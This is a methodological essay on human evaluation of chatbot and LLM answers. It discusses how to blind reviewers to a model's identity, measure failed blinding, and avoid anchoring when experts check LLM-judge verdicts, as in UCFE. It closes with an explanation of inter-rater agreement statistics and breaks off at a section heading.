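Most teams begin by deleting sentences that identify a chatbot as the source of an answer. Krichevsky and colleagues removed phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" from ChatGPT's replies in their study of drug queries in Hannover, as Ayers and colleagues had done before them. This is quick, but such phrases often come with advice to see a doctor or a warning about the answer's limits, and that warning may be the most useful sentence for a patient. An editor should cut as little as possible and publish a list of the cuts.

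To hide visible differences in layout, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, removed bullet points and other typical signs of AI writing before mental health clinicians compared GPT-4's advice with that of human experts. Ben Shitrit and colleagues went further by also standardising length and language style.

Editing answers to hide which model wrote them also changes what reviewers judge, because layout and length are part of what a user receives. In GDPval, GPT-5 lost to human professionals mainly because of its formatting, so if OpenAI had reformatted every file before grading, it would have hidden the model's main weakness. Length is harder to standardise than layout, because someone shortening a 200-word answer to 80 words has to choose which points to drop, and the reviewer then judges those choices as well as the model's work. Shortening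 can also remove faults that should lose marks, such as five paragraphs of background before the main point.

Citations raise the same problem. In Real-POCQi, Feng and colleagues ran the comparison both with and without citations, which seems the best approach when money allows. If the ranking stays the same, readers need not worry much about either version.

Researchers can also avoid heavy editing by asking the model for the right format. Franke Föyen and colleagues gave GPT-4 access to 20 advice columns from the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* and told it to imitate a psychologist writing for such a column, and the answers then needed only minor edits. However, the result applies to GPT-4 with those columns and instructions, and someone who types the same question into an ordinary chatbot may get a rather different answer.

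Shuffling the answers is the easiest way to hide which model wrote each one. The software or the researcher should reshuffle them for every question. If one model is always Response A, a single slip, such as a leftover "as an AI language model", reveals the source of every other answer in the set. Reshuffling also keeps one model from benefiting throughout if reviewers tend to favour the answer they read first. The team has to keep an accurate key, because an error would credit one model with another's wins. Reviewers also can't comment on habits that only show over many answers, such as a model hedging every time.

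Finally, someone has to keep the key showing which model wrote each answer from anyone whose decisions it could influence, including the analysts. They decide which ratings to exclude and how to treat missing ones, and could unintentionally favour one system. Ben Shitrit and colleagues gave the analysis to a blinded researcher who had taken no part in collecting the data. A blinded analyst may miss faults that would be obvious to someone with the key, such as one model's answers all breaking off at the same length, so another person should check the answers before the review begins.

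Reviewers can have clues to who wrote an answer even without the key. All three reviewers in Hannover had co-written the paper, so they knew its design. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may also have known from the study by Ayers and colleagues that chatbots tend to write longer replies than physicians. They defend this choice of reviewers by saying that the work needed people with specific levels of experience. Outside reviewers with the same experience would have been harder to find, but would have had less reason to think about who wrote each answer.

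None of these steps removes every clue. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that software can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text, even when the words are shuffled. Reviewers may not notice the same patterns, so the only way to know whether a particular group remained blind is to test them.

### Asking reviewers to guess

In Hannover, blinding failed almost completely. The least experienced reviewer, a resident in the first year of practice, correctly identified ChatGPT's answer for 69 of the 70 queries, and the other two reviewers did so for all 70. ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words and the physicians' had a median of 77, so a reviewer who always picked the longer answer would probably have done well. The reviewers' experience with chatbots may also have helped. Krichevsky and colleagues call the result de facto unblinding, but they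 did not examine which features gave the answers away.

Clinical trials have a similar problem when patients work out whether they received the drug or the placebo, and trial researchers have a standard measure for it. Bang's blinding index is

*BI* = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all guesses.

If the researchers allow "don't know", it counts only in the denominator. The index is 0 when people are right as often as they are wrong, as expected from coin-tossing. It is 1 when every guess is right and −1 when every guess is wrong. For the first-year resident in Hannover, it is (69 − 1) / 70 = 0.97.

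When reviewers see answers one at a time, researchers should calculate the index separately for each source. A reviewer who always guesses "AI" would score 1 on the AI's answers and −1 on the human ones. The average of 0 would suggest perfect blinding, and this reviewer indeed can't tell the answers apart. But reviewers who guess at random would also average about 0, and they might rate the answers very differently.

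The table applies the index to three studies, assuming that everyone had to choose one source or the other.

| Study | Who guessed | Whose answers | Correct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krichevsky and colleagues | First-year resident | ChatGPT-3.5 | 98.6% | 0.97 |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | Each of the other two reviewers | ChatGPT-3.5 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Franke Föyen and colleagues | 43 mental health clinicians | GPT-4 and human experts together | 45% | −0.10 |
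| Shekar and colleagues | 98 members of the public | GPT-3, accurate answers | 53% | 0.06 |
| Shekar and colleagues | 98 members of the public | GPT-3, inaccurate answers | 50% | 0.00 |
| Shekar and colleagues | 98 members of the public | Doctors | 50% | 0.00 |

The mental health clinicians did no better than chance, although they were all licensed psychologists or psychotherapists. Their 45% was not significantly below half. The material explains much of the contrast with Hannover. The researchers had told GPT-4 to copy the format of the human answers and had edited out the remaining signs of its authorship. The human answers were polished newspaper columns with a median of 834 words, so a long reply did not stand out as it would among short notes from a drug information centre. Relationship advice also contains fewer facts that a model can get plainly wrong.

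Participants in the MIT study could not use length to identify the source either. GPT-3's answers and the doctors' averaged between 40 and 47 words, with no significant difference. Participants still rated their confidence in their guesses at around 3.9 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong. Counting correct guesses is therefore a better test of blinding than relying on a reviewer's statement that the source was obvious.

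The index covers only the question the researchers asked, which in all three studies was whether a person or an AI wrote the answer. When every answer comes from a model, researchers need to ask which model wrote it. Reviewers who use one product daily may recognise it when others don't. Such recognition is one possible reason physicians with an OpenEvidence account favoured OpenEvidence more strongly in Real-POCQi.

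It is also safer to collect all the ratings before asking for guesses, because reviewers who have just written "AI" on a form may score the answer accordingly. The Swedish clinicians used the same form to rate each answer and guess its authorship, so anyone who went on to a second pair already knew that AI authorship was in question. Haverals and Martin kept all mention of AI out of their blinded condition, which protects the ratings better but rules out asking for a guess with each answer.

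### A correct guess can be the result of a bad answer

The Hannover reviewers may have recognised ChatGPT and marked it down for being ChatGPT, but its errors could also explain both the low scores and the correct guesses. One of its answers described tazobactam, which doctors give together with an antibiotic, as a sedative. Another described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A clinical pharmacologist who reads such an error will give the answer a low score and will also conclude that no colleague wrote it. In that case, the correct guess does not affect the score.

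A high blinding index shows that reviewers knew or could infer which model wrote an answer, but not whether they used that knowledge in their reviews. The same problem arises in drug trials, where patients who recover quickly tend to guess correctly that they had the real drug.

In the Hannover study, two further investigators, who had no other part in running or analysing it, picked out the most clinically relevant errors on each side. ChatGPT's were false statements about drugs, such as that tazobactam is a sedative, while the physicians' were omissions, such as failing to mention that a blood pressure drug might be causing a patient's depression. ChatGPT's statements would be false whoever wrote them, so it is safe to believe that ChatGPT-3.5 gave worse answers than the drug information centre. It is harder to say how much worse, because the scores may combine the effect of real errors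 with the effect of recognising a chatbot.

The Swedish study has the same problem in a less obvious form. Although the clinicians guessed no better than chance, their guesses were closely linked to their ratings. They gave a mean of 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality to answers they attributed to an expert, and 2.93 to answers they attributed to AI. For emotional empathy, the means were 4.12 and 2.42. They also preferred the answer they believed to be the expert's in 93.55% of cases. When the ratings are grouped by who actually wrote the answers, GPT-4 scored as well as the experts on quality and somewhat higher on emotional and motivational empathy.

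Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards perceived human expertise. That is possible, but the guesses were not randomly assigned, so the ratings may have influenced the guesses. Clinicians might have attributed answers they found cold to AI and answers they found warm to a psychologist. This probably explains at least some of the gap, because 1.7 points on a five-point scale is much larger than one would expect from the other label experiments.

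Only an experiment can separate the two. The literary study could do so because the researchers swapped labels at random, so a passage's quality could not determine its label. A team that has already run an ordinary blinded review could partly separate them by having an editor rewrite some human answers in a chatbot's style and some chatbot answers in a human style, without changing the content. If the rewriting changes the scores, reviewers are responding to the apparent source, or at least to the presentation. If the scores stay much the same, the unblinding probably did little to bias them.

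### Why unblinded reviewers may agree too well

Reviewers can agree because they all know which model wrote an answer, so high agreement is usually, but not always, a strength of a study. Krichevsky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than chance. They treated values of 0.800 and above as reliable, and values below 0.667 as insufficient.

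| What the three Hannover reviewers judged | Krippendorff's alpha | The researchers' description |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer was better | 0.943 | Reliable |
| Quality of information | 0.789 | Moderate |
| Whether the answer contained wrong information | 0.486 | Insufficient |
| Quality of language | −0.160 | Insufficient |

Three reviewers who ignored the content and always preferred the shorter answer would agree perfectly about which answer was better. If they also gave every physician's answer a 5 for quality and every chatbot's answer a 2, the median scores from the Hannover reviewers, they would agree perfectly on quality too. The two highest figures in the table therefore can't show that the reviewers reached their verdicts independently by reading closely.

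The alpha of 0.943 also depends on how the votes are coded. It matches the published counts if each vote is coded as A or B, with the order of the answers shuffled. Coding the same votes as "physician" or "chatbot" gives an alpha of about −0.01, because 207 of the 210 votes went to the physicians, and when nearly every vote goes one way, chance alone predicts nearly complete agreement. Neither coding is wrong, but the first gives a high alpha when reviewers pick the same answer in each pair, which three people who had all recognised ChatGPT would do easily.

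Recognising the author helps a reviewer less in judging a specific factual claim, and the reviewers agreed much less on such claims. On language, they differed mainly in how strict they were. The specialist's median score for ChatGPT's language was 3, and one resident's was 5.

### When two hidden sources still look different

Blinding can also partly fail, so that reviewers can sort the answers into two groups without knowing which group is which. This happened in *FinAutoRubric*, a careful finance study by Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026). They built a system in which language models write rubrics for grading financial research, and tested whether analysts preferred grading with those rubrics or with ones from human experts. Three experienced in-house analysts compared the two for 45 questions from three public benchmarks.

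The researchers labelled the rubrics "alpha" and "beta". They reassigned the labels for every question, so that identifying one rubric would not help identify the next, and balanced them so that the expert's rubric was alpha 23 times. They also mixed the benchmarks together and hid which one each question came from.

The point values undermined this blinding. The system shares out 100 points in steps of 0.1, while the expert rubrics used whole numbers or gave one point to every criterion. An analyst could therefore see that alpha in one question and beta in the next came from the same source, despite the reshuffling. An analyst who worked out from a single pair which source used decimals could then have identified who wrote every rubric in the set. Lee and colleagues point out the difference in formats, and they had told the analysts not to weigh point format or writing style. That instruction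 may stop analysts from rewarding decimals, but they can still notice them.

Rounding every rubric to whole points out of 100 would have hidden the decimals, but some expert rubrics would still have stood out because all their criteria had equal weight. Removing the weights would have kept the analysts from judging whether the points were well distributed, which was part of their task.

During the review, the analysts could also use a coding assistant to search the web and verify numbers. Analyst A used it for every question and analyst B for none. Analyst C used it to verify numbers for most questions and to help word the explanations, but stated that the preferences and ratings were C's own. Checking figures is sensible and an analyst would do it at work, but the assistant is itself a language model, and its account of what is wrong with a rubric may influence the analyst who reads it.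 Its web searches might also have found the expert rubrics, because the benchmarks publish them.

Across all three analysts, the system's rubric won 107 of 135 comparisons and the expert's won 21, with seven ties. The assistant is unlikely to account for this result, because Analyst B's verdicts involved no assistant and B also preferred the system's rubrics (p < 0.001). The point formats may still have influenced all three analysts, and one who suspected that the decimals came from the firm's own system would have had some reason to favour those rubrics.

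### What a study should report about blinding

Many published studies don't give readers enough information to judge whether the models' identities stayed hidden. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 137 chatbot studies which found that researchers often described the blinding of evaluators poorly or left it out. The paper introduces AQAT:RoB, a form for assessing the risk of bias in studies where people judge language models' answers to medical questions. The user gives a separate rating of low, high or unclear risk for the questions, the reference answers, the models' answers, the evaluators and the outcomes.

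Under AQAT:RoB, researchers should describe every measure that kept the evaluators, and the researchers themselves, from knowing where an answer came from. They should also provide evidence of whether the measures worked, for example by asking evaluators if they could identify the AI's answers. Ye and colleagues ask for this evidence because evaluators may recognise a language model's style despite simple blinding. If a paper does not give enough information, the tool's user should rate the risk as unclear, so stating only that "evaluators were blinded" no longer earns full credit.

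Other parts of the form cover details that can undermine a comparison even when reviewers don't know which model wrote each answer. Researchers should report any changes to the questions, the exact prompts, and how they chose among several answers to the same question. They should also keep the prompts the same throughout testing. The Ben-Gurion study would probably not meet this last requirement, because physicians did the prompting in one stage and researchers did it in the other.

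In a pilot, four physicians applied the form to 16 studies, two to each study, and agreed on 86.1% of the ratings. The form sets no limit on how many correct guesses count as a failure of blinding, so users must choose their own. The Hannover study would do well on disclosure because it describes its blinding measures and reports a test of them. But a strict user would rate its risk of bias as high because the reviewers recognised nearly every answer, and Ye and colleagues suggest that one high rating will usually make the whole study high-risk. A more lenient user might reply that reviewers who know their field will always recognise answers with certain errors, such as mistaking insulin for a painkiller.

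## Letting experts overturn a verdict that contradicts their knowledge

Most expert reviewers described so far reached their own verdicts, but the reviewers for UCFE started from verdicts an LLM judge had already given and replaced one only if it directly contradicted their expertise. This rule can catch bad verdicts, but it also makes the experts and the judge appear to agree more than they do.

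### How UCFE used its experts

For UCFE (User-Centric Financial Expertise), Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one that built InvestLM) surveyed 804 people, nearly all in China and the United States, about the financial tasks they do. They then put together 330 questions covering 17 tasks, such as detecting insider trading, predicting share prices and summarising the risks in a prospectus. Thirteen of the tasks are conversations in which GPT-4o simulates the user. In one, it plays a writer who needs the opening sections of an asset valuation report and raises concerns if the answers fall short.

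The researchers tested eleven models, all now old. An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared two models' dialogues at a time and chose a winner or declared a tie. Its prompt included hints about what a good answer should contain, often with a reference answer. The researchers converted the verdicts into Elo scores. Tongyi-Finance-14B-Chat, a fairly small model with extra training on financial text, came first with 1,157, while GPT-4o came fourth with 1,118. Two other LLM judges produced similar scores, but they could have made the same mistakes as the first. The ranking was surprising enough that people who know finance needed to check it.

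For that check, 15 finance students and professionals each received 10 existing results, without the models' names. They assessed each result and chose again if it directly contradicted their expertise. Yang and colleagues then recalculated the Elo scores from the reviewed results and compared them with the judge's. The correlation was 0.78 (Pearson's *r*, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none), and they concluded that the benchmark aligns well with human preferences. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts the reviewers changed, how many of the 15 were students, or any measure of inter-rater reliability.

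### The profit-margin example

The paper includes one screen from the reviewers' interface, which shows a question about a toy factory. The factory spent 31 million yuan making goods that it sold for 43 million, and the question is how much higher its gross profit margin is than its net profit margin. The gross margin is the share of sales left after production costs, and the net margin is the share left after all other expenses as well. The difference is therefore the other expenses divided by sales.

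Model A counts 1.5 million yuan for management, 2.5 million for sales staff, 0.5 million for research and development, 1.3 million for bank interest and 1 million for tax. These add up to 6.8 million, or 15.8% of sales. Model B omits the research costs and gets 14.6%, so a reviewer who knows accounting should prefer A.

The screen also shows a hint with the reference answer, 15.8%. Even someone who has never studied finance can pick the winner by comparing the last line of each answer with the hint. The judge's prompt contained such hints too, so agreement between the reviewer and the judge on this question is weak evidence that either understands accounting. The hint is still useful if the aim is to get the verdict right, because it protects reviewers from arithmetic mistakes.

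Hints are riskier for open-ended tasks. In the valuation task, the judge's prompt treats an answer as incorrect unless it gives the date the parties signed their agreement. The source information printed in the paper doesn't contain that date. A valuation expert could reasonably object to the requirement, but might accept it after reading it in a hint.

### Why 0.78 does not measure independent agreement

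UCFE lets experts overturn a verdict only if it contradicts their knowledge, so they may leave a verdict in place even if they would have reached a different one themselves. Video referees in football similarly step in only for a clear and obvious error, and most decisions stand.

Let *a* be the probability that an expert would reach the judge's verdict independently, and *v* the probability that an expert overrides a verdict they disagree with. The final verdict matches the judge's if the expert agrees with it, or disagrees but lets it stand:

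observed agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*)

If *a* is 0.65 and *v* is 0.4, observed agreement is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.86. Experts who disagree with about one verdict in three would then appear to disagree with only one in seven. The table gives the result for other values.

| Independent agreement (*a*) | Observed, if experts override every disagreement | Observed, if they override 40% | Observed, if they override 10% |
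|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

If experts override only a tenth of the verdicts they disagree with, a poor judge looks nearly as good as an excellent one.

Reporting the override rate would help but would not be enough. Observed agreement of 0.86 means that experts changed 14% of the verdicts, which could also happen with *a* at 0.30 and *v* at 0.20. An *a* of 0.30 is slightly worse than picking at random among the two answers and a tie.

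Researchers can separate the two by planting some verdicts that they know to be wrong and counting how many the experts overturn. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) proposes a test of this kind for people who check labels from language models. The share overturned estimates *v*, and *a* is then 1 minus the override rate divided by *v*. If the override rate is 14% and experts catch 40% of the planted errors, *a* is 0.65. The planted errors must be about as subtle as the real disagreements, though. If they are so obvious that experts catch 80% of them, the same override rate gives an *a* of about 0.83, which makes the judge look better than it is.

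The 0.78 is also a correlation between whole models' scores, which can match even when individual verdicts differ. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* cites work on conversational systems in which two rankings agreed perfectly while agreement on individual labels was as low as 0.12.

The paper doesn't make clear which of the judge's verdicts went into the comparison. If the judge's scores came from the same 150 results that the reviewers saw, the correlation would have been 1 if the reviewers had changed nothing, so 0.78 would mean that they changed a fair number of verdicts. If the scores came from the full benchmark of tens of thousands of comparisons, chance alone would keep the correlation below 1.

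Chance could have a large effect, because each model appears in only about 27 of the 150 results. An average score over 27 results has a sampling error of roughly 9 percentage points, and judging by the published win counts, the models' true averages have a standard deviation of only about 12 points. Even if reviewers changed no verdicts, a random sample of 150 results would correlate with the full ranking at around 0.8. The published figure is therefore not enough to tell whether reviewers changed many verdicts or none.

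Even without these problems, the estimate would be very uncertain. If it is based on 11 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.94.

### The case for the rule

The override rule is better suited to correcting verdicts than to measuring agreement. Experts often differ over close calls, and replacing one debatable verdict with another achieves little. An expert's insistence that a verdict contradicts an accounting rule is much stronger evidence that the verdict is wrong. A team can use such objections to fix the judge's prompt or the reference answers, even if it learns little from the verdicts that reviewers did not overturn.

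Another argument for the rule is that it saves experts time, and there is some evidence for this. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. They covered 96 words a minute when they started from an unlabelled transcript and 225 when they checked labels from GPT-4. But 225 words a minute is close to ordinary reading speed, which leaves little time to consider which of 20 topics fit a paragraph.

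Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that suggestions from GPT-4 saved crowdworkers no time in a similar task. The workers took 54 seconds per item without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. In UCFE, a conscientious reviewer has to read both dialogues before deciding whether the judge was wrong. Choosing a winner then takes a few more seconds, so the rule saves much time only if reviewers read less carefully.

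The rule probably catches plain errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, prepared greenhouse gas figures with planted errors and asked 2,784 online participants to check them, presenting them as figures an AI had extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of the misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could not recognise without understanding the rules for which emissions count.

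These participants were not experts, and an accountant would surely do better on the conceptual errors. Still, people checking an existing verdict will probably notice a missing expense more readily than an unsuitable valuation method. That is a problem for a benchmark that recruits experts because they can judge the method.

### When the existing verdict changes the expert's mind

The formula treats *a* as fixed, but anchoring on the judge's verdict can change it. People anchor even on irrelevant numbers. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes the classic experiment, in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. People estimated 25% after seeing the wheel stop at 10 and 45% after seeing it stop at 65. A judge's verdict is usually more informative than a wheel, so experts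 have more reason to rely on it. Replacing the expert with a second LLM judge would not solve the problem, because earlier scores influence LLM judges too.

The policy experts in the study by Choi and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-4's suggested labels. Each expert labelled one transcript with the suggestions and another without. Their chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4 (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. One expert's kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.84, but another's rose only from 0.60 to 0.62.

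The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four experts and the two conditions used different transcripts. Still, the rise shows that experts can agree with a model far more after seeing its answer than they would have before. Their decisions weren't necessarily worse, since GPT-4 may have pointed out topics they had overlooked.

Schroeder and colleagues measured how seeing a model's suggestions first affects an evaluation. They asked crowdworkers to tag 200 quotes from community conversations in New York, many of them about Covid vaccination. The crowd's majority tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people worked unaided, and by 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's tags first. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the increase.

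The researchers then scored GPT-4's tags against the crowd's using F1, which combines how many of a model's tags are right with how many of the right tags it finds. The same GPT-4 tags scored 0.47 against tags from unaided people and 0.79 against tags from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. UCFE's check has the same circularity, because it tests the judge against people who started from the judge's verdicts. The effect is probably smaller there, since a finance professional checking a sum should be harder to sway than a crowdworker interpreting a quote.

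Reviewers sometimes reject a suggested answer. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators corrected many of the wrong labels a model suggested. Findings on grammar labelling are mixed. An early study found that people produced better labels by correcting a program's output than by starting from scratch, but *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found the reverse after adding a round of review to the labels made from scratch.

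Susceptibility also varies with the reviewer's attitude. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, people sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Two teams could therefore get different override rates from the same verdicts because one had hired more sceptics. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, so paying reviewers more may not help.

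### When prior belief changes the verdict

Anchoring pulls experts towards the existing verdict, but their own beliefs can lead them to reject a correct one. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) showed how strongly a study's conclusion can affect experts' opinion of its quality. He sent a made-up study to 75 reviewers from a journal of behaviourist psychology. The study tested whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop, which behaviourists largely denied.

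All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods. Some then saw results that supported the behaviourist position, while others saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so the results contradicted it. On a scale from 0 to 6, the first group rated the methods 4.2 on average and the second group rated them 2.4.

The manuscript accidentally stated that the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 25% of the reviewers who saw the welcome results pointed this out, compared with 71% of those who saw the unwelcome ones. The reviewers were evidently able to spot the mistake, but looked harder when they disliked the conclusion. A UCFE reviewer who distrusts an investment strategy might likewise search for errors in the answer that recommends it and skim the other answer.

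Mahoney had only about a dozen reviewers in each group, and he inferred their beliefs from the journal they worked for. He also had no comparison group from the opposing camp, so his reviewers may simply have liked positive results. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a larger trial that gives some support to that explanation. In it, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave the positive version higher marks for its methods. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a paper's conclusion affects how closely experts check it, but less clear how much of this comes from loyalty to a theory.

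Surprising advice has a similar disadvantage among the general public. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults accurate health advice that only sometimes matched common expectations. One unexpected recommendation was to treat a patient's chest discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the unexpected advice as less credible, particularly when the stakes were high. The effect was about as large as that of attributing the advice to an AI instead of a nurse, and sometimes larger.

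Experts know more than the public, so their surprise is a better sign that something is wrong. A UCFE reviewer should be suspicious of an answer that puts a company's net margin above its gross margin. But this can happen if the company has large income from outside its main business, and a finance student who has never seen such a case might overturn a correct verdict. The instruction to override whatever contradicts one's expertise also covers matters of opinion, such as whether a share is cheap.

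Experts may find it hard to tell which of their views are common knowledge in their field. Mahoney asked his reviewers to predict how closely their ratings would match other reviewers', on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their average predictions ranged from 0.69 to 0.74, but the actual agreement ranged from −0.07 to 0.30.

The two biases may not cancel out. Anchoring probably matters most on close calls, where the expert has no strong view and lets the verdict stand. Prior belief has the most effect when an answer surprises the expert, including when the answer is correct but new to them.

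### Other ways to let an expert disagree

The simplest alternative is to have experts judge before they see any verdict. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared this order with showing the verdict at the start. In their study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's conclusions together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's conclusions.

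When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its conclusions from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The difference came mostly from less serious findings. For critical ones, such as those that threatened the animal's life, the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists took more care with them. Both groups spent about the same time on a typical image, roughly two and a half minutes.

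Radiologists who had committed to their own findings revised only 5% of those on which they initially disagreed with the AI. This was a drawback for diagnosis, because the AI was more accurate overall. In an evaluation, the same reluctance to revise is useful, because researchers want to know what experts think without the judge's influence.

With little extra work, UCFE could have had each reviewer choose a winner before seeing the judge's verdict, then decide whether to change their mind. The first choices would measure independent agreement, and the revisions would show how many disagreements the experts were willing to drop. Researchers could show the reference answer between the two steps to separate its effect from the verdict's.

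Experts also need a way to reject both answers, and an ordinary pairwise comparison doesn't provide one. Under UCFE's prompt, the judge is supposed to mark some answers as incorrect but can return only 1, 2 or tie. If Model A's answer had also left out the research costs, the judge could only have declared a tie. With a "both wrong" option, a reviewer could record the objection and still name the less bad answer for the ranking.

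The team can also require experts to give a written reason for each override. Others can then tell a misread table from a difference of opinion, and a third expert, if the team wants one to settle the matter, has something to assess. But the extra work discourages people from objecting. Beck and colleagues tested a similar requirement by making half of their participants supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one.

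Those participants rejected fewer of the wrong figures, but also fewer of the correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers took participants' characteristics into account. In an override study, such a requirement would lower *v* and so make the judge look better, even if the final verdicts were just as accurate. Asking experts for a sentence of explanation whether they uphold or overturn the verdict would remove the incentive to agree, though it would take more time.

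A stricter version would require the expert to cite a source, such as an accounting standard or a section of securities law. This would suit UCFE's questions about financial regulation, where an expert who is right can usually point to the rule. It would also help reduce the influence of prior belief, because an expert who can't find a source for an objection may realise it is only an opinion.

For other questions, requiring a citation would exclude much of the knowledge that experts are hired for. An analyst may know from experience that a forecast is unrealistic without being able to cite anything that proves it. Experts can also look selectively for sources that support them. No experiment seems to have directly tested how this requirement changes experts' verdicts, so it would be safer to make the citation optional and report sourced and unsourced overrides separately.

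Finally, reviewers should be able to abstain. UCFE's tasks range from insider trading to share-price prediction, and few people could judge all of them well. Under the override rule, a reviewer who can't tell whether a verdict is right has no grounds to contradict it, so the verdict stands and counts as agreement. Suppose a third of the results fall outside the reviewers' competence, and they agree with the judge on 65% of the rest and override every disagreement. Observed agreement would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.65, or about 77%.

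Letting reviewers abstain would keep these empty agreements out of the total. But abstentions can bias the results in another way, because reviewers are likely to skip the hardest questions and leave an easier set. Researchers should therefore report how often reviewers abstained on each task and send the skipped questions to someone who knows the subject better.

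## Measuring agreement between experts

Researchers have several experts judge the same answers separately, then compare their verdicts to find out how much a result depends on who judged. The simplest comparison is percent agreement, the share of answers that two reviewers judged the same way. With three or more reviewers, researchers usually average it over all pairs of reviewers.

Percent agreement can be high even when reviewers' judgements have little in common. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives an example in which annotators checked a news sentence for 31 kinds of bias. One annotator ticked two kinds and another ticked three others, yet they matched on 26 of the 31 boxes because both had left those empty. Experts using a long checklist to mark faults in a financial answer would have the same problem, and adding faults that never occur to the list would raise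 their agreement further.

### Correcting for chance

Most agreement statistics subtract the agreement that chance would produce. If *P* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then

coefficient = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

The result is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. The statistics differ mainly in how they estimate *C*.

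Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers who sort answers into categories. Chance agreement, *C*, is the agreement they would reach if each kept their own acceptance rate but ignored the answers. In an example from *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter in statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook, one rater puts 55% of cases in one of two categories and the other puts 40% there. Chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.49. The raters agree on 75% of cases, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.51.

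Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which suits ordered scales. *P* and *C* become average credits instead of shares of exact matches. If two ratings are *d* steps apart on a scale whose ends are *D* steps apart, the credit is

- linear weights: 1 − *d*/*D*
- quadratic weights: 1 − (*d*/*D*)²

On a five-point scale, two ratings one step apart get 0.75 of full credit with linear weights and 0.94 with quadratic weights, so a paper needs to state which it used. Linear weights also work for pairwise verdicts if a tie counts as the midpoint between A and B. Two verdicts then get half credit when only one reviewer calls a tie. GDPval used this rule to calculate its 71% agreement. Chance alone produces at least 50% agreement under this rule, so GDPval's chance-corrected agreement is at most (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42.

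Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from everyone's ratings. The difference is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch when the categories are unordered, and the squared distance between the ratings when they are scores. Alpha works with any number of reviewers and with missing ratings, although an answer that only one person rated is excluded because it has no second rating for comparison.

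Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which four observers rate twelve items from 1 to 5, with seven ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the numbers are treated only as names for categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as scores with equal steps.

For two reviewers and unordered categories, alpha and kappa are close but not identical, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, describes them as equivalent. Alpha pools the reviewers' ratings, whereas kappa uses each reviewer's own acceptance rate, so kappa is higher when one reviewer is stricter than the other. If one reviewer accepts 80 of 100 answers and the other accepts 50 of those 80 and none of the rest, kappa is 0.40 and alpha is 0.34.

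Gwet's AC1 starts from a different idea of luck. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, counts an agreement as lucky only if at least one reviewer was guessing. With two categories, a guess matches the other verdict half the time. Nobody knows how often reviewers guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the verdicts are split. If π is the average share of answers that reviewers accept, the estimated share involving a guess is 4π(1 − π), and half of that is

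*C* = 2π(1 − π)

When reviewers' verdicts split evenly, AC1's formula gives an estimate of 100% guessing. This is a strong assumption, because verdicts would also split evenly if reviewers judged carefully and half the answers were good. AC1 extends to more categories and reviewers, and a weighted version called AC2 covers ordered scales.

### The same 87% agreement, two very different kappas

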